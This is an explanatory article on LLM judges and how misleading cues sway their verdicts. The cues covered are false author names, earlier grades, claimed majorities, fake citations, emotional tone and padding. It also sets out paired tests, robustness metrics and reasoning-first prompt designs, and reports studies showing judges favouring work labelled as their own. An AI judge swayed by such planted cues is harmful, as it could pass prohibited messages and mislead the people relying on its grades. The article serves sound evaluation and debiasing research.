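# Chain-of-Thought and Self-Consistency for Debiasing LLM Judges, and Their Limits Against Misleading Cues

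## What an LLM judge does and how a wrong label can mislead it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to grade, label or compare pieces of text. Developers use LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of the quality of a story or a piece of advice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the practice. It had models such as GPT-4 compare chatbots' replies and checked their judgments against those of human raters.

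A judge's output, called its verdict, can differ between runs of the same prompt. Verdicts also shift with irrelevant details, such as a note naming the model that wrote the answer. A misleading cue is anything in the prompt that pulls a verdict away from what the judged text supports. Two popular remedies are chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling the judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and self-consistency, which means sampling several reasoned verdicts from the same prompt and combining them, usually by majority vote.

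### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses LLM judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material being evaluated, C is the context, and ⊕ joins the two. P is the language model, which generates text according to its learned probabilities, and E is the verdict. C contains the instructions and grading criteria, along with anything the surrounding software adds, such as earlier conversation, a reference answer, or a record of previous grades. The model receives all of this as one text, so a false statement in C can influence the verdict in the same way the criteria do.

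In the scoring format, the judge receives one candidate answer (the text being judged) and returns a number. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave its judge a news article, a summary of it and a definition of coherence, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. Other judges score from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100. In the comparison format, usually called pairwise, the judge receives a question with two candidate answers and picks the better one. Many pairwise prompts allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between good answers from a tie between bad ones. A judge can also answer yes or no, or choose a category from a list.

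Zheng and colleagues point out that each format has drawbacks. When answers are compared in pairs, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring avoids this, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and absolute scores are likely to change more than preferences do when the operator changes the judge model.

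Many judges also write a rationale, an explanation given with the verdict. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, includes one judge that outputs only its choice between two answers and another that first writes its own answer to the question, analyses both candidates, and then chooses.

Judges are used most visibly in benchmarks, where their verdicts determine how AI models rank. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that judges also supply rewards in training. Their errors matter more there, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Liu and colleagues raised this worry early on about judges that favour machine-written text. Companies also use judges to check content and to run revision loops, in which one model writes a draft and a judge accepts it or sends it back. The judge in such a loop may only choose between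 two stock phrases, one meaning that the draft needs changes and the other that it does not.

Old verdicts accumulate in loops and multi-stage checks. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways an earlier verdict can stay in the prompt of a later call. It may be a tag on a revised draft, a label passed from one stage to the next, or the result of a model's previous evaluation of its own work. Developers of these systems often assume that each verdict is independent of earlier ones.

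### Variance and bias

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word or word fragment at random, weighted by probability. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge after a few words and end in different verdicts. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely option.

Suppose a candidate answer deserves 7 out of 10, and a judge that sees it without any label grades it 6, 8, 7, 6 and 8 on five runs. The mean is 7 and the average squared error is 0.8. All of that error is variance, the part that changes from one sample to the next. Now suppose someone adds a false line to the prompt saying that an earlier reviewer gave the answer a 3, and the five grades become 5, 6, 4, 5 and 5. The mean is now 5, and the two-point drop is bias, the part of the error that stays the same no matter how many times the judge is sampled.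 The average squared error rises to 4.4, of which 4 (two squared) comes from bias and 0.4 from variance.

Averaging several independent samples divides the variance by the number of samples but does not change the bias. If the grades above are typical, averaging five of them would reduce the unlabelled judge's expected squared error from 0.8 to 0.16. The error of the judge with the false line would fall only from 4.4 to 4.08, and even with a thousand samples it would stay just above 4.

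The misled judge in this example is also the steadier of the two: it returned the same grade three times out of five, while the unlabelled judge never returned any grade more than twice. How often a judge gives the same verdict when the same prompt goes in again is its repeatability. An operator who chose between these two set-ups on repeatability alone would choose the worse one. (Some papers call repeatability "self-consistency", which invites confusion with the voting method.)

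Whether an influence on a judge counts as bias depends on whether it changes between samples. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied judges that favour whichever candidate is in a particular position. If the order is fixed, this preference pushes every sample the same way, so resampling cannot remove it. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the scores, so that each candidate got the advantage once. An operator could do something similar with author names, but only after noticing that the names are there. Until someone notices such a label, it remains in every sample.

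### Where the two methods came from

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting. A common way to give a model a new task was to put a few solved examples in the prompt, each a question followed by its answer. The Google Research team added the working between the question and the answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the sample answer works out that two cans hold six balls and adds them to the five before stating the total. Given eight such handwritten examples, a sufficiently large model also wrote out working for new problems, and solved more of them. The problems were arithmetic, commonsense questions and small symbol puzzles, such as joining the last letters of two words, and each had an answer that a marker could check. As *A Survey of Large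 Language Models* (2023) recounts, the worked examples later proved unnecessary, because a plain instruction to think step by step is enough to elicit the reasoning. Judge prompts generally rely on an instruction of this sort. Reasoning models, which their developers train to reason at length before answering, do not need the instruction.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) followed within months, from an overlapping team. Until then, a model using chain of thought typically wrote a single solution, taking the likeliest next word at each step. Self-consistency instead samples many solutions, 40 per problem in the main experiments, and keeps the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The method relies on the hypothesis that a hard problem usually has several sound routes to its one correct answer, while faulty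 solutions are less likely to agree with one another. According to the paper, it applies only where answers come from a fixed set, since otherwise matching answers can't be counted.

Judging often lacks the single right answer that chain-of-thought and self-consistency both assume. Competent people disagree about whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4. Researchers applied both methods to judging anyway in 2023, and "chain of thought" came to cover quite different procedures. In G-EVAL, the model writes a list of evaluation steps from the task description and criteria, and this list becomes part of the judging prompt. The steps contain no reasoning about the particular summary being judged. Zheng and colleagues told their judge to solve the question independently before grading anyone else's solution. The team that studied position bias had the judge explain the merits of both candidates before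 scoring them, took several such samples, and averaged the scores instead of counting votes as in the original self-consistency method. I would be surprised if these three procedures gave the same protection against a misleading cue.

Self-consistency's hypothesis that errors scatter across different answers applies least well when the judge is given a wrong label. If the prompt describes a prohibited message as compliant, the label can lead the faulty samples to the same wrong answer, and a majority vote may return that answer.

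### Kinds of wrong label

A wrong label is a misleading cue that gives false information about who wrote a candidate, what grade it received earlier, whether it is correct, or what the right answer is. A candidate's position or length can also mislead a judge, but neither is a statement that can be true or false.

Ye and colleagues illustrate several kinds of label with the question of whether 3.11 or 3.8 is larger. For authorship, they attribute the wrong answer to GPT-4 and the right one to Llama-7B, a much weaker model. For a claimed majority, they add a line to the instructions saying that 90% of people think the first answer is better. For borrowed authority, they add an invented textbook citation to the wrong answer. They also consider a notice that a text is a refined version of an earlier one, which may well be true. Even a true label can be irrelevant, since knowing who wrote an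 answer doesn't help determine which number is larger.

The claimed majority is in the instructions, where software can find and remove it. The invented citation is harder to remove because it is in the candidate answer, which the judge has to read, and deleting all citations would also delete the real ones.

An earlier grade or category is the kind of label most likely to reach a judge by accident, through the loops and hand-offs described above. It is also the hardest to classify as irrelevant, because a grade from a competent reviewer is evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention research on human raters in which seeing earlier scores can improve calibration. Whether a judge should ignore such a grade depends on what the operator wants from the second verdict. If the operator wants to catch the first grader's mistakes, a second verdict that relies on the first is less useful than it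 appears.

Other labels are meant for the judge to use. In reference-guided grading, which Zheng and colleagues proposed for mathematics, the prompt includes a solution for the judge to check the candidates against. The judge model generated that solution itself in a separate call, so it could be wrong. They also tried adding three example verdicts to the prompt, one where the first answer wins, one where the second wins and one tie. GPT-4 wrote those verdicts as well, and the team was unsure whether the examples would introduce new biases. An example with a wrong verdict gives the judge an incorrect label to imitate, though that label applies to a different candidate.

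Labels the judge should ignore and reference answers it should use need different standards of success. If the judge should ignore a label, it succeeds when its verdict is the same with or without the label, and the operator loses nothing by deleting the label. With a reference answer, that test would fail a judge for following its instructions. If the reference is wrong, a judge that marks down a correct candidate has in one sense done what the prompt asked. Someone has to decide in advance whether the judge should defer to the reference, overrule it or report the conflict, and a prompt that only supplies the reference doesn't settle this.

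### A compliance judge with an earlier label

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip show the problem in an ordinary business setting, using data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Humans labeled each of 441 messages as compliant, drifting (presumably straying from the campaign's description) or shaft, the system's term for prohibited content. An earlier classifier, built on the small open model Llama-3-8B, had already sorted the messages and agreed with the human label on 49.66% of them. The judge, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 run at temperature zero, assigns each message a category afresh.

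The team split the messages by whether the classifier had categorized them correctly. They used the 222 it got wrong to test whether the judge would correct the mistake. The judge assessed these messages in a blind condition (the same judging prompt with the label removed), then with only a notice that the item was a revision, and then with the classifier's wrong category in the prompt. The team used the 219 messages the classifier got right to test whether a false label could spoil a verdict that the judge would otherwise get right. They labeled each message with one of the two incorrect categories, chosen at random and kept fixed across all runs. The judge assessed these messages with and without the false label under an ordinary prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt, and a prompt with a warning to disregard such metadata.

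The classifier's own mistakes probably cluster on messages that are hard to classify, where the wrong category is at least plausible, while the invented labels were assigned at random to messages that a small model had managed to classify. In both sets of wrong labels, the metadata block containing the category also differs from the bare revision notice in other ways, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole block rather than the category alone.

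Of the 219 correctly classified messages, 119 were drifting, 100 were shaft, and none were compliant. A random false label will therefore be "compliant" about half the time, and a judge that follows that label will pass a message the system is meant to stop.

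## Testing whether a wrong label changes the verdict

The design of the Infobip experiment suits almost any judge. It runs the same messages through the same prompt with and without a label, so a difference between the verdicts cannot come from the messages. The difference could still come from chance variation between runs, so a sound test also measures that variation and adds a few conditions to rule out other explanations.

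### The paired test

The procedure below, for a judge that compares two answers, takes most of its parts from two existing designs. In the benchmark CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), Ye and colleagues sent each prompt twice without any cue to measure chance variation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) held pairs of summaries fixed and varied only the label.

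1. Collect pairs of answers from the judge's real workload, including close ones, and note the correct verdict wherever someone knows it. Freeze the texts.
2. Decide at random which candidate comes first in each pair, and keep that order in every later step.
3. Judge all pairs blind.
4. Judge them blind again with the identical prompt. Switch off any caching that would simply return the stored reply.
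5. Add the true labels and judge again.
6. Flip the labels, so that each candidate carries the other's, and judge again.
7. Put an uninformative label of similar length in the same place, and judge again.
8. If a cue can sit on a single candidate, as a citation can, run it once on the better candidate and once on the worse.

The test needs the true label as well as the flipped one because, if verdicts move in the same way under both, the judge is reacting to the presence of a label and not to its content. The uninformative label checks this more directly. Tapwal and colleagues used a badge that looked credible but carried no information. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested notes saying that one of the two assistants belonged to a group that faces discrimination, with a note calling it a software engineer as the control. GPT-4o changed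 about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the groups, which would have looked like prejudice if it had not also changed about 4 in 100 for the software engineer.

In CALM's published data, the better answer always comes first, so a judge that favours the first answer would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues reshuffled the pairs so that the better answer came first in half of them.

The last step is needed because a cue can make a judge less likely to choose an answer, not just more likely. If a judge distrusts citations, a fake citation on the worse answer pushes it towards the correct verdict, so its test results improve. The harm appears only when the citation is on the better answer. For a claimed majority or a famous author, the direction of the effect is predictable enough that testing the cue on the worse answer is sufficient.

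### Counting changed verdicts

For each of n items, let y be the first blind verdict, y′ the second blind verdict and ŷ the verdict with the label in place. Then:

- consistency rate: CR = (number of items where y′ = y) / n
- robustness rate: RR = (number of items where ŷ = y) / n
- excess: E = CR − RR

Ye and colleagues defined RR and CR, which measures repeatability over two runs. Lukassen and colleagues added the excess, which is the share of verdicts that change with the label minus the share that change on a plain repetition.

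Suppose an operator tests 200 items. Eight verdicts change on blind repetition, so CR = 192/200 = 0.96. Thirty-two change under the wrong label, so RR = 168/200 = 0.84. The wrong label therefore yields 24 more changed verdicts than blind repetition, a difference of 0.12.

RR can be badly misleading unless it is compared with how often the judge repeats its verdict when nothing changes. In CALM, GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.6% of its verdicts on repetition and 85.8% when model names replaced the neutral "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so the names had no measurable effect. Claude 3.5 kept 91.5% of its verdicts on repetition but only 61.0% when the prompt claimed that a majority favored one answer. At least most of that 30-point drop is a real effect, but its exact size is uncertain because CALM computed the repetition rate once for the whole dataset, not separately for the items in each test.

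The excess can understate a label's effect, because a chance change sometimes reverses a change made by the label. Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a judge that changes 10 verdicts in 100 by chance and a cue that changes 20. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20 and changes about 8 of the other 80. This leaves 26 visible changes, compared with 10 on repetition, so E is 0.16 although the true share is 0.20. If chance and the cue act independently on a two-way verdict, then E = q(2CR − 1), where q is the true share of verdicts the cue changes. For the 200 items above, q would be 0.12/0.92, or about 0.13. The team decided against making this correction routinely, because chance and cues probably both tend to change close calls, in which case they are not independent. The excess never overstates the effect, provided chance changes are as common with the label as without it.

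To account for sampling error, Lukassen and colleagues resampled their items 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for each excess, and called it a bias only when the whole interval was above 0.05. By my rough calculation, the 200-item example has an interval of about 0.06 to 0.18 and would just meet that standard. With 50 items and the same rates, the interval would run from about zero to 0.24, which is too wide to be useful.

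The items have to be different texts, because sending one text a hundred times shows precisely how the judge treats that text but little about how it treats others. In their experiment with earlier scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 calls per setting on only 20 texts, so they calculated their intervals by resampling the texts.

### Shifts in score and accuracy

Counting changes works poorly for a judge that returns scores, since a move from 7 to 6 counts as much as a move from 7 to 2. The usual measure is the shift in mean score, which is the mean with the label minus the mean in the blind condition. A positive shift means the label raised scores on average, and a negative shift means it lowered them. The shift can hide an effect, though, because increases and decreases can cancel out. This can happen with flipped labels when one label raises scores and the other lowers them, so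 the mean should be calculated separately for each label.

The shift in accuracy is the same subtraction, computed on items with a known correct verdict. It can be zero even when the label changes many verdicts, if as many change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

When a judge sorts texts into categories, a more specific measure than the drop in accuracy is the share of its correct blind answers that change to the wrong category named by the label. For example, if the judge classified 150 messages correctly when blind and 21 of them switch to the named category once the label is added, the share is 14%. If 3 of the 150 switch to that category when the blind test is repeated, the label accounts for 18 of the 21 switches, or 12% of the 150. The drop in accuracy would also include messages that moved to a third category, which suggests confusion more than copying.

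All these measures need a separate blind condition for every prompting method. Suppose a plain prompt is right 80% of the time blind and 70% with a wrong label, while a prompt that asks for reasoning is right 90% of the time blind and 76% with a wrong label. The reasoning prompt is more accurate in both conditions, but it is also more easily misled, because the wrong label lowers its accuracy by 14 points and the plain prompt's by 10. Someone who compared only the labelled runs would wrongly conclude that reasoning protects against the label. An operator who only wants the most accurate prompt can use that comparison, but a claim that reasoning removes the bias has to be checked against the drop from blind accuracy.

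Tapwal and colleagues' label-anchoring metric compares each labelled run with the same method's blind run, and Kapetanovic and colleagues pair their prompts the same way. Each method also needs its own repeat run, since verdicts may well vary more from run to run when a prompt produces long reasoning.

### Why a steady judge can still be wrong

A judge that always picked the first answer would have a CR of 1, an RR of 1 under any author name and an excess of zero, but in a shuffled test it would be right only half the time. Real judges can come close to this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest repeat reliability, 0.992. When they ran each pair in both orders, an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen's share was 19 percentage points away from that.

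Raw agreement with human labels is a better check than repeatability, but it flatters judges when one verdict is common. If humans approve 90 messages out of 100 and a judge approves all 100, the two agree 90% of the time and the judge has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. For the judge that approves everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is zero.

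Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons from Zheng and colleagues, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of roughly one third, for three equally common verdicts. I don't think that can be the whole explanation, because chance agreement of one third would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, and if kappa includes them, they could account for much of the difference. The advice to report kappa next to the percentage is still sound.

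Kappa can also be very low when one label dominates, even if raw agreement is high, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out of a validation table for that reason. If 4 of 100 messages break the rules, and the judge catches one, misses three and wrongly flags two others, agreement is 95% but kappa is about 0.26. For a compliance team, kappa is arguably the less misleading figure, but the plain counts (one of four violations caught, two false alarms) are clearer than either. The same human-labelled items can later help to correct the judge's average error.

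### How judges of 2024 and 2026 respond

The October 2026 study by Lukassen and colleagues is mainly about typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. For comparison, the team ran the same CALM tests on seven LLM judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from CALM's original line-up, and five newer models from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They ran each judge twice on 972 original prompts and once on 13,251 prompts with a cue.

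The pairs come from two sets. The first has 533 maths and science questions with two answers each. Both answers are meant to be correct, but one is clearer and more coherent. The second has 439 questions, from programming to role play, each with one answer that the source dataset marks as preferred and one it marks as rejected. The researchers used the first set for changes to an answer's tone, length or reasoning, and the second for everything else.

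The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts. The last column shows how many of the 2026 judges have an interval entirely above 5. I left out a test in which the cue breaks the better answer's reasoning, because the verdict should change in that case.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges: median (range) | 2026 judges with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 35 (29 to 38) | 5 of 5 |
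| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 29 (26 to 35) | 5 of 5 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 14 (10 to 19) | 5 of 5 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 12 (9 to 32) | 3 of 5 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 5 (1 to 6) | 0 of 5 |
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 3 (1 to 6) | 0 of 5 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer, weak model's on the better | 10 | 6 | 2 (1 to 6) | 0 of 5 |
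| Note about what one assistant likes to eat | 4 | 5 | 2 (1 to 7) | 1 of 5 |
| Note naming a group that faces discrimination | 4 | 3 | 2 (0 to 2) | 0 of 5 |
| Note naming a software engineer | 4 | 4 | 2 (−1 to 2) | 0 of 5 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 1 (0 to 3) | 0 of 5 |

Position bias, the best-known bias of LLM judges, has nearly disappeared, and so has most of the effect of model names and claimed majorities. When shown a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that popularity doesn't measure accuracy and chose the better answer.

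Citations, tone and padding still affect verdicts, but they now turn judges against the answer that contains them. Without an added citation, the median 2026 judge picked the better answer 67% of the time. A fake citation raised that to 89% when it was in the worse answer and lowered it to 31% when it was in the better one. A test that, like CALM, added citations only to the worse answer would have made these judges appear to improve. An emotional tone cut accuracy from 97% to 30% when it was in the better answer, but changed almost nothing when it was in the worse one.

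It is debatable how much of this is bias. GPT-4-Turbo invented the citations, and some are implausible, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation about the last step in a bird's development. A careful human might also mark down an answer for that. The tone test has a similar problem. The better answer in that set is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. A rewrite that opens with a question about whether things really need spelling out may remove that advantage. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both points. I put more weight on the low numbers for names and majorities, because the text of the answers stays the same in those tests.

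The judges had some protection when those low numbers were measured. The judging prompt includes instructions not to favour certain names and to write a short explanation before the verdict, and two of the 2026 models cannot run without some hidden reasoning. Repetition also still changes between about 2% of verdicts (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 9% (Claude Haiku 5.5) on the second set of questions.

The set-up can matter as much as the model. For GPT-4o under a claimed majority, CALM's figures imply a gap of 13 points between CR and RR, while Lukassen and colleagues found a gap of 3. CALM used temperature 0.7 and 150 items, and the paper doesn't specify which answer the majority favoured. Lukassen and colleagues used temperature zero and all 439 items, shuffled the order, and always had the majority favour the worse answer. I can't tell which of these differences is responsible, and either number may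 be a poor estimate for a different prompt.

### False author names

Two other studies left much more room for author labels to affect the verdict. In one, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with true labels and with two rotations of false labels. The models voted for the best post under each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

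Judges viewed a post more favorably when it was labeled as Claude's and less favorably when it was labeled as Gemini's, whichever model had written it. Gemini gave its own posts 11% of its votes when they carried its real name and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude gave its own posts 47% of its votes without labels, 60% under its own name and 18% under Gemini's. Across the study, votes shifted by up to 50 percentage points and ratings by up to 12, mostly in informativeness. Much of that gap probably arises because a small change in how good two posts seem can flip a vote.

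Content still affected the votes. When Claude's posts carried ChatGPT's name, Claude gave them 54% of its votes, more than it gave them without labels. Saraf and colleagues used only ten titles and do not report how often the models changed their votes on an unchanged repeat, so readers cannot calculate how far the label shifts exceed that baseline. Shifts of 30 or 40 points are still hard to attribute to chance.

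Names mattered much more here than they did a year later, perhaps partly because the judges are older. They also may not have been told to ignore names, since the description of the experiment mentions no such instruction. The posts may have been close in quality too, since three strong models wrote them to the same brief, and there is some evidence that closeness matters. The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested give a probability with each verdict. For most cues, 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, against 3% of those above 0.9. This is the reason to include close pairs in a test, since almost any judge will look robust on easy ones.

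Real names also make it hard to tell why a judge prefers a label. If Claude prefers posts labelled Claude, it may be favouring itself, or it may share a general opinion that Claude writes well. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these explanations by using labels that described a candidate only as the judge's own selection or as another language model's.

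They also had models select story ingredients instead of writing prose, so that a judge could not recognize its own phrasing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same ten models then graded the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, dimensionality (how far the ingredients depend on one another), coherence and whether the story seemed worth telling.

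For each judge, the team matched 40 of the judge's own selections with 40 by other models that it had graded almost equally without knowing who had made them. The judge then scored every selection under both labels, three times each. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, while the true source of the selection had no detectable effect (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by amounts ranging from about 0.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

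Chae and colleagues used the blind scores to work out which label was responsible. Six judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, which may mean that the extra line itself lowered them. The design did not include an uninformative label, which would have settled that. This breakdown is also less secure than the overall difference, because its baseline is the same blind scores the team used to choose the pairs.

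The researchers set reasoning effort to high for every model that has the setting, and extended reasoning still did not make these judges immune to wrong labels. The experiment doesn't establish whether extended reasoning helped, because it had no run at lower effort.

Choosing story ingredients is an unusual task, and the team repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals scored on a 10-point scale. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Such shifts would partly cancel out in a total across criteria, so the paired test should report each criterion separately.

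## Writing a prompt that makes the judge reason first

Whether a judge's stated reasons affect its verdict depends on when the judge writes them, what the prompt tells it to consider, and what kind of model it is. The sample prompts below are for a judge that checks draft replies to customers who want a refund.

### Before or after the verdict

Each word a language model picks depends on the words before it, so when the verdict comes first, the explanation that follows cannot change it. Instead the verdict shapes the explanation, as Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, point out. If the judge had happened to pick the other reply, it would have explained that choice instead. This prompt puts the verdict first:

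> Here are a customer's question and two draft replies, A and B. On the first line, write A or B to show which reply is better. Then explain your choice in two sentences.

An operator who doesn't need the explanation can delete the last sentence and save money without changing the verdict much. To get reasoning that can influence the verdict, the prompt has to reverse the order:

> Here are a customer's question and two draft replies, A and B. Discuss the strengths and faults of reply A, then those of reply B. Do not say which is better until you have discussed both. End with a line containing only A or B.

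This order is meant to stop the judge from choosing a verdict on first impression and then justifying it. The third sentence is there because a rationale that opens with "Reply B is clearly better" still puts the verdict first, even if the formal verdict comes at the end. A stricter version makes the judge quote evidence before it decides, which may matter more when the prompt also contains an earlier label.

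Software can put the score before the reasoning without anyone noticing. Many judges return their output as named fields, and if the score field comes before the reasons field, an ordinary model writes the score first, even if the instructions ask it to think carefully.

The argument for asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict is based mostly on how models generate text. The experiments described below compare reasoning first with giving no reasons, so they don't test whether it works better than giving reasons after the verdict.

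### Free reasoning or fixed criteria

A judge that reasons freely also chooses what to discuss, and it may choose differently each time. It might focus on completeness when one reply is much longer than the other, then on politeness in the next pair. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this "situational preference" in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* To test for it, they had judges write a rubric (a list of grading criteria) once for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. This reduced the share of pairs with unstable verdicts by 16.1% compared with free reasoning.

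The operator can also write the criteria:

> Judge the two replies by these questions.
> 1. Does the refund policy below support every statement in the reply?
> 2. Does the reply answer what the customer asked?
> 3. Does it include every step the customer needs to take?
>
> Write one sentence about each reply for each question. If only one reply passes question 1, choose that reply. Otherwise weigh questions 2 and 3 equally. End with a line containing only A or B.

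Fixed criteria keep the standard the same for every pair and stop a charming reply from winning on a quality the operator doesn't care about. Without the rule about question 1, the judge would still decide how to weigh the criteria.

A rubric helps a judge that lacks clear criteria more than one that needs to check a calculation. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 3, a family of open models with built-in reasoning, or "thinking", that can be switched on and off. The test used RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On safety questions, a rubric raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version (4B) from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking without a rubric raised it only to 87.7%. On reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code, the rubric raised accuracy from 77.1% to only 78.5%, while thinking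 raised it to 96.1%.

The safety result probably overstates what a rubric would do in practice. Each safety rubric in the experiment states whether the correct response is to refuse or answer the request, which is often most of what the judge has to work out. An operator who receives a mixture of dangerous and harmless requests can't supply that in advance.

### One verdict or several scores

Even with fixed criteria, a single overall verdict leaves some of the weighing to the judge. The alternative is to ask about one criterion at a time and let software combine the scores:

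> Score the reply below from 1 to 5 for accuracy, meaning how well the refund policy supports what the reply states. Ignore its tone and completeness, which other checks cover. Give your reasons in two sentences, then write the score alone on the last line.

The operator sends a similar prompt for each of the other criteria to keep one quality from influencing the score for another. A fluent style, for example, can make a reply seem more accurate. Separate calls are safer than asking the judge for all the scores at once, because each score can then influence the next. Wang and colleagues describe the same dependence when a judge scores two answers in one reply.

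Adding scores also lets high scores on other criteria offset a low accuracy score. Suppose the total is 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × clarity. A false but thorough and clear reply that scores 1, 5 and 5 totals 3, the same as a mediocre reply that scores 3 on everything. If accuracy is essential, the software needs a minimum accuracy score as well as a sum.

Some criteria also produce much noisier scores than others. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three open models rated news summaries on four criteria, with a separate prompt for each, and repeated all the ratings three times. Two of the models gave fairly repeatable scores for coherence and factual consistency but very unstable ones for fluency. In a weighted total, fluency would add noise in proportion to its weight. The experiment did not total the scores, so it cannot show whether a total would match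 human opinion better than one overall verdict.

A judge's scores may not match its direct choices between answers. Feng and colleagues had each judge score every answer twice, averaged the two scores, and compared the resulting order with the judge's choices between pairs. For GPT-5-Chat, the most consistent judge, the two methods agreed on 78% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different strength, but on 42% when all the answers came from one strong model. Tied scores may account for part of that gap.

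### Reasoning models

A reasoning model needs only a short prompt, with no instruction to reason:

> Use the criteria below to decide which reply is better. Answer with only A or B.

The prompt's last sentence avoids paying for a second explanation and makes the verdict easy for software to read. An ordinary model given the same prompt will return a verdict without reasoning, so an operator who switches models has to check the prompt again. If the operator wants reasons for the record, the prompt can ask for a few sentences before the verdict, but the stated reasons may differ from the reasoning that produced the verdict.

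Reasoning models usually have a setting for how long they reason. Feng and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort and found that its verdicts became somewhat more stable as effort increased.

Very small models can fail to give a verdict in the required format. The smallest Qwen 3 model that Jayarao and colleagues tested (0.6B) did so on 13.9% of reasoning problems with thinking on, compared with 7.5% with thinking off. The 4B model almost never failed in either mode. Software should count missing verdicts separately, because recording them as ties makes formatting failures look like indecision.

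### What reasoning changes when there is no wrong label

The four studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning first improves a judge:

| Study | Judges | Task | Effect of reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o and three small open models | Score answers from 1 to 9, with software using the mean | Less accurate in most of 40 comparisons |
| Wang and colleagues | The same four | Choose between two answers | Small judges more accurate, GPT-4o mixed |
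| Feng and colleagues | 13 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Choose between two answers, ties allowed | 10 judges more stable on easy pairs, 7 on close pairs |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B and two reasoning models | Check whether a summary is faithful to its article | No gain in repeatability or accuracy |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen 3 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | Choose between two answers | More accurate, by about 10.5 points at 4B |

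#### Scores and their probabilities

Before a judge model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Without random sampling, the printed score is normally the most likely one (the mode). If the provider returns the probabilities, software can replace the printed score with the mean, calculated by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

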